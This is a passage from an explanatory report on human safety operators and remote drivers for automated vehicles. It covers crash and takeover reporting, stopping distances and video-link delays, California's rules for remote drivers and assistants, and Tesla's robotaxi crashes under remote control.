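California could have kept records of precautionary takeovers and dropped the misleading score. Companies could report who started each takeover, why, and what share of simulated variations of it ended in a collision. Researchers could then look for patterns, such as operators repeatedly taking over at the same junction before anything had technically failed. These reports would take more work than the current ones, but companies already need most of this information to improve their software.

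### Crashes with an operator aboard

Crashes are harder to leave out of the records than takeovers, because they usually involve other people. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA. According to the Assembly's summary, companies reported 927 in the twelve months before June 2026. Since 2021 they have reported 218 crashes with injuries, most of them minor, and two deaths. These totals combine driverless vehicles with those that had an operator, so they can't show how well operators prevent crashes.

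Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, examined reported Level 4 crashes in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They judged 22% of the crashes serious enough, or possibly serious enough, for a reasonable person to call the police. Two-thirds of these happened in driverless operation, so about a third presumably happened with an operator aboard. Comparing the safety of driving with and without an operator would also require the number of miles driven each way.

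The study's main result covers only Waymo's driverless vehicles, whose rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. Applying this figure to test vehicles with operators would be a mistake, because they may run less mature software on less familiar roads. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that the IIHS also considers federal monitoring inadequate for a large expansion of automated driving. Teoh and colleagues had to read the crash descriptions one by one, which they say will not be possible as the number of reports grows.

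Rear-end collisions were the most common type of crash in earlier Californian records, making up 58% of crashes from 2018 to 2022, according to a study the Assembly cites. This high share does not necessarily mean a high rate per mile, because a vehicle that seldom hits anything will mostly have crashes in which someone else hits it. Waymo's driverless vehicles were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human drivers.

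Hard braking can still contribute to rear-end collisions. After several such collisions, NHTSA investigated Cruise, then a robotaxi developer, in 2023 over inappropriate hard braking. It closed the case in 2024 after a software recall. An operator can do little about such braking except press the accelerator in time.

The Swiss records contain a similar crash. On 30 November 2026 the Swiss Federal Roads Office, ASTRA, released an overview of incidents in its pilot trials. Robotaxis in one trial, in the Furttal valley near Zurich, may drive themselves at up to 80 km/h, with a safety driver always at the wheel in the first phase, according to ASTRA's *Übersicht Pilotversuche*. In February 2026 one of these robotaxis was standing in a queue when another vehicle hit it from behind, according to The Machine Record's *An automated-driving test vehicle standing in a queue in the Furttal*, which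 draws on the overview. Nobody was hurt. The overview does not state whether the ADS was on. That hardly matters for a vehicle standing in a queue, but an investigator would need to know it to understand a crash during a takeover.

Few public records describe such crashes in detail. One exception is the NTSB's account of the Tempe crash, in which the operator switched off the ADS by steering just before the impact.

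A Pony.ai test vehicle hit a centre divider and a traffic sign in California in October 2021, within 2.5 seconds of its automated driving system shutting down. The shutdown happened because a harmless rounding difference was wrongly treated as an error in the vehicle's position. The Assembly's account does not state whether anyone was in the driver's seat. An operator who reacted in 0.83 seconds, the average for Google's operators after an alert, would have had at most 1.7 seconds left to steer or brake, and one who took 2.4 seconds would have had at most 0.1 seconds.

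California's data-recording rule can miss crashes like these. The vehicle must save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before any collision that occurs "while the vehicle is operating in autonomous mode". An operator who brakes or steers just before the impact ends autonomous mode, so on a literal reading the rule would not have covered the Tempe crash. The federal reporting order avoids this problem by including crashes in which the ADS was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the impact. California could use the same window for its data recorders, and require them to store when the operator made the first input and when the vehicle released the controls.

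## What if the operator is not in the driver's seat?

Some companies have the operator sit in the passenger seat, ride in a shuttle with no steering wheel, or supervise the vehicle from an office hundreds of miles away. Each arrangement removes or delays some of the controls available in the driver's seat.

| Person | Steering | Braking | Stopping | How quickly it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor in the passenger seat | Can grab the wheel of an ordinary car | No pedal | A stop button, if there is one | Reaction time, then as hard as the designers chose |
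| Attendant in a shuttle without a wheel | None, unless there is a joystick or similar control | Only through the stop button | Emergency button | Reaction time plus the time to reach the button |
| Remote driver | Yes, over a radio link | Yes, over the link | Yes | Reaction time plus a few tenths of a second, once connected |
| Remote assistant | Can only suggest a path | None | Can order a controlled stop | Usually seconds after the vehicle asks for help |

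### In the vehicle, but without pedals

A monitor in the passenger seat can see a hazard as early as someone in the driver's seat can, but can't reach the brake. Grabbing the steering wheel may make things worse. If turning the wheel switches off the whole ADS, as it did in Uber's test vehicle, the monitor ends up steering a car that nobody can brake. A company that uses such monitors should make the car slow down when someone pulls on the wheel.

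A stop button is safer, and pressing it doesn't have to take longer than pressing a pedal if the monitor's hand is already there. But the designers decide how hard the car then brakes, and the monitor can't make it brake harder, as an operator with a pedal could. From 20 m/s (45 mph), a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in 29 m, while one braking at a gentle 3 m/s² needs 67 m.

The attendant in a shuttle without a steering wheel has a similar problem at lower speed. Suppose a shuttle is travelling at 30 km/h, the top speed of Continental's prototype, and the attendant takes 1.5 seconds to notice a hazard and press the button. If the shuttle then brakes at 5 m/s², it travels about 19 m in total before it stops. At 15 km/h, the total is 8 m. The attendant may also hesitate, because hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor. Stopping also doesn't help if a lorry is reversing toward the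 shuttle.

The California DMV defines the driver's seat as a sitting or standing position from which a person can perform the driving task. A standing attendant with a joystick could therefore qualify as a test driver, but an attendant with only a stop button presumably could not, and neither could someone monitoring from the passenger seat of an ordinary car. A company needs a driverless permit to test with either of these two in California.

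### How remote driving works

A remote driver has a steering wheel and pedals, or a joystick, but sees the road on a screen. Every action goes through six steps:

1. Cameras on the vehicle record a picture, and a computer compresses it.
2. A radio link, usually a mobile network, carries it to the remote driver's workstation.
3. The workstation unpacks the picture and displays it.
4. The remote driver notices a hazard, decides what to do, and brakes or steers.
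5. The link carries the command back to the vehicle.
6. The drive-by-wire system moves the brakes or steering.

Only the fourth step depends on the human. The other five add a delay, during which the vehicle keeps moving. If they take 0.3 seconds in total, a vehicle at 20 m/s travels

20 × 0.3 = 6 m

before any human reaction is counted. On a dry road, this lengthens the 59 m stopping distance calculated earlier to 65 m.

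Delay also makes steering harder. A remote driver who corrects a drift doesn't see the result at once, so they may steer further and then have to correct in the other direction. They also can't feel the road through the wheel, which matters most on ice.

*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, by Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026), cites earlier work showing that remote driving tolerates small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. An operator who has learned to brake slightly early for a delay of 0.2 seconds will brake too late if the delay suddenly rises to 0.5 seconds.

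### How long are the delays in practice?

*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a Kia Soul driven remotely over a 5G network. Video took 202 milliseconds on average to travel from the camera to the screen, but a message took only 47 milliseconds to cross the network and return. Most of the delay therefore came from recording, compressing and displaying the video. Adding half the network round trip for the operator's command brings the total to about 226 milliseconds. At 20 m/s, the car travels about 4.5 m in that time, before the brakes or steering respond.

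Cauchi and colleagues tested the video link in Modena, Italy, on a car averaging 30 km/h. The car sent every packet of video twice, once over 5G and once by short-range radio to receivers beside the road. When both copies arrived, the short-range one came first 96.7% of the time. But short-range radio worked only near the receivers, while 5G covered the whole route more evenly, so using both gives the remote driver a backup.

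In the laboratory, the camera-to-screen delay was 150 to 160 milliseconds. 5G adds about 18 to 20 milliseconds, for a total of roughly 170 to 180. The typical target for remote-driving systems is 100 to 150 milliseconds. Cauchi and colleagues did not measure the full delay on the moving car, where it could have been longer.

The table shows companies' one-way delays from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which Senator Edward Markey's office published after he questioned seven American developers in February 2026. A dash means the publication gives no figure.

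| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

The companies supplied these figures themselves and may not have measured the same steps. Every company with a figure in the table says its remote staff only advise the vehicle, which makes delay less dangerous. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. Tesla's missing figure matters most because Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets remote staff drive on public roads.

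### What must happen when the link drops?

If the link to a remote driver fails, nobody is driving, so the vehicle has to detect the failure and respond by itself. With a remote assistant, the ADS is still driving if the link fails.

A watchdog timer can detect missing commands. At 10 mph, a car that waits 0.3 seconds for the next command travels 1.3 m before it starts to brake, and another 3.3 m if it then slows at 3 m/s². It also needs a safe steering command over that distance, because holding the last one could take it off the road. The car could instead hand the driving back to the ADS, but the ADS may have requested help because it could not handle the situation.

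A frozen picture is harder to detect than a dead link. The remote driver may see a clear road and keep sending valid commands while a pedestrian steps in front of the car. If each picture has a time stamp, the workstation can warn the driver when the picture is old, and the vehicle can reject commands based on old pictures.

The companies' letters to Markey describe several responses to a lost connection. Aurora (2026) says that if nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's car moves to or stays in a safe position and comes to a controlled stop. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Tesla told Markey that it checks the connection's quality before the car accepts direct commands, but did not explain what the car does if the connection fails during remote driving.

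Markey's office objects that these plans assume the vehicle can reach a safe place without advice, which is a fair concern for a prototype. Before driverless testing, California requires companies to monitor the link continuously, use a redundant communications network, and describe what the ADS can do if the link degrades or fails.

### Remote drivers and remote assistants in California

California's 2026 rules distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver performs all or part of the driving task, or the fallback, in real time. A remote assistant can give the vehicle information, advice or a new goal, or alert it that it needs to reach a minimal risk condition, but can't drive it. Remote drivers need a state permit and must meet the same driving-record requirements as test drivers. Remote assistants need training and a valid driver's licence.

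Both must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop "in its current travel path" and keep it there. This gives the assistant an emergency stop, but it only works in the lane and is of little use if nobody is watching. Waymo's assistants don't monitor its vehicles continuously, and respond only when a vehicle sends a request for help. The average request takes "a matter of seconds", including the delay on the link. A vehicle at 20 m/s covers 100 m in 5 seconds, so Waymo leaves collision avoidance entirely to the ADS.

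The wait could be much longer if many vehicles request help at once. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that a power cut in December 2025 stalled nearly 1,600 of Waymo's vehicles. If 1,600 vehicles requested help from 70 assistants at once and each request took 10 seconds, the last vehicle would wait almost 4 minutes.

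A remote assistant's advice can be dangerous even though the ADS can reject it. According to Markey's office, the NTSB found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. An ADS can check whether a suggested path is clear of obstacles, but it is less able to check an answer about what a scene means, because its own uncertainty about the scene prompted the request.

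Remote advice can also come close to driving. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained employee prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering held at a fixed angle. The employee chooses when the car moves and how far it turns, though Waymo says it does not use remote drivers and has never used this tool outside training.

For driverless testing and deployment, companies must give the state the average and maximum delays between the vehicle and the remote assistant, and describe how they tested the safety of their operations with those delays. The rules set no upper limit on the delay. The requirement mentions only remote assistants, but delay matters more for remote drivers, so a company that uses remote drivers should supply both figures for them too.

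### Tesla's safety monitors and remote drivers

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, usually in the front passenger seat. It began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company. In September it began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that NHTSA was evaluating that rollout.

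Motorhead counts 43 robotaxi crashes in Tesla's federal filings since July 2025, 19 with a monitor in the front seat and 24 without one. These totals can't show whether a monitor with pedals would have prevented any of the crashes. A remote driver was in control in five of the 43. The table also gives the distance the car would travel at the reported speed during a 0.3-second delay.

| Crash | What the remote driver was doing | What the car hit | Speed | Distance in 0.3 s |
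|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, July 2025 | Moving a car that would not proceed | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph | 1.1 m |
| Austin, January 2026 | Helping with navigation | A barricade at a construction site | 9 mph | 1.2 m |
| Houston, May 2026 | Leaving a dead-end road | A tree stump | 2 mph | 27 cm |
| Dallas, August 2026 | Moving forward between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph | 5 cm |
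| Austin, August 2026 | Driving through an alley | A dumpster | 1 mph | 13 cm |

Walford gives the speed in Houston, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* gives the January barricade and speed. All the other details come from Lambert (2026), *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*.

Delay may have contributed to the first two crashes, but it does not explain the one in Dallas well, because the car would have moved only 5 cm in 0.3 seconds. The remote driver more likely misjudged the gap. A delay limit alone would not prevent such crashes. Remote drivers also need a clear view of the car's corners, and perhaps sensors that stop the car before it touches something.

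Engadget reports that the safety monitor was behind the wheel in both the July and January crashes. If so, the car crashed each time even though someone inside had a brake pedal. A company that uses both a remote driver and a person in the driver's seat needs a clear rule about who is responsible for braking.

Lambert points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. But crash reports don't include takeovers that went well, so they can't show how risky remote driving is. Outsiders would also need the total number of takeovers, but Tesla, like the other six companies, refused to tell Markey how often its remote staff step in.

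The filings also make it hard to tell who was driving. Only three of the five list a remote operator in the field for the driver, and the other two became known when Tesla stopped redacting its crash descriptions in May 2026. According to Motorhead, Tesla reported the ADS as engaged in all five. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) quotes the Houston filing, in which Tesla wrote that the ADS "was being supported remotely" when the car entered a grassy slope. An engineer reading that description could easily conclude that the software was steering when a human was.

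Tesla's letter to Markey describes remote driving as a last resort. It is meant to move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it. Remote staff can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph, though elsewhere in the letter Tesla says the car must be stationary first. All five crashes happened below 10 mph, which probably kept the damage down. But the limits also prevent a remote driver from taking over from an ADS that is making a mistake at 45 mph.

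During the months when Tesla had monitors in the passenger seat, they were therefore the only people who could have caught such a mistake. Without pedals, a monitor who saw a crash coming might have been unable to brake hard enough, so the monitor was no substitute for an operator. A former manager has also sued Tesla, accusing it of overextending the safety operators who oversaw its robotaxis (Campbell, 2026, *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*). If the allegation is true, some of those operators may have had trouble noticing hazards at all.

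Tesla says its ADS is designed to perform the whole driving task safely, in common and uncommon situations, without remote help. On that view, a monitor doesn't need pedals because the ADS handles emergencies itself. This is reasonable for a finished Level 4 system, but a system that still needs a monitor can't be assumed to handle emergencies, because the monitor is there to check whether it does. Driving-school cars have a second brake pedal on the instructor's side, and a test car with a passenger-seat monitor could have one too.
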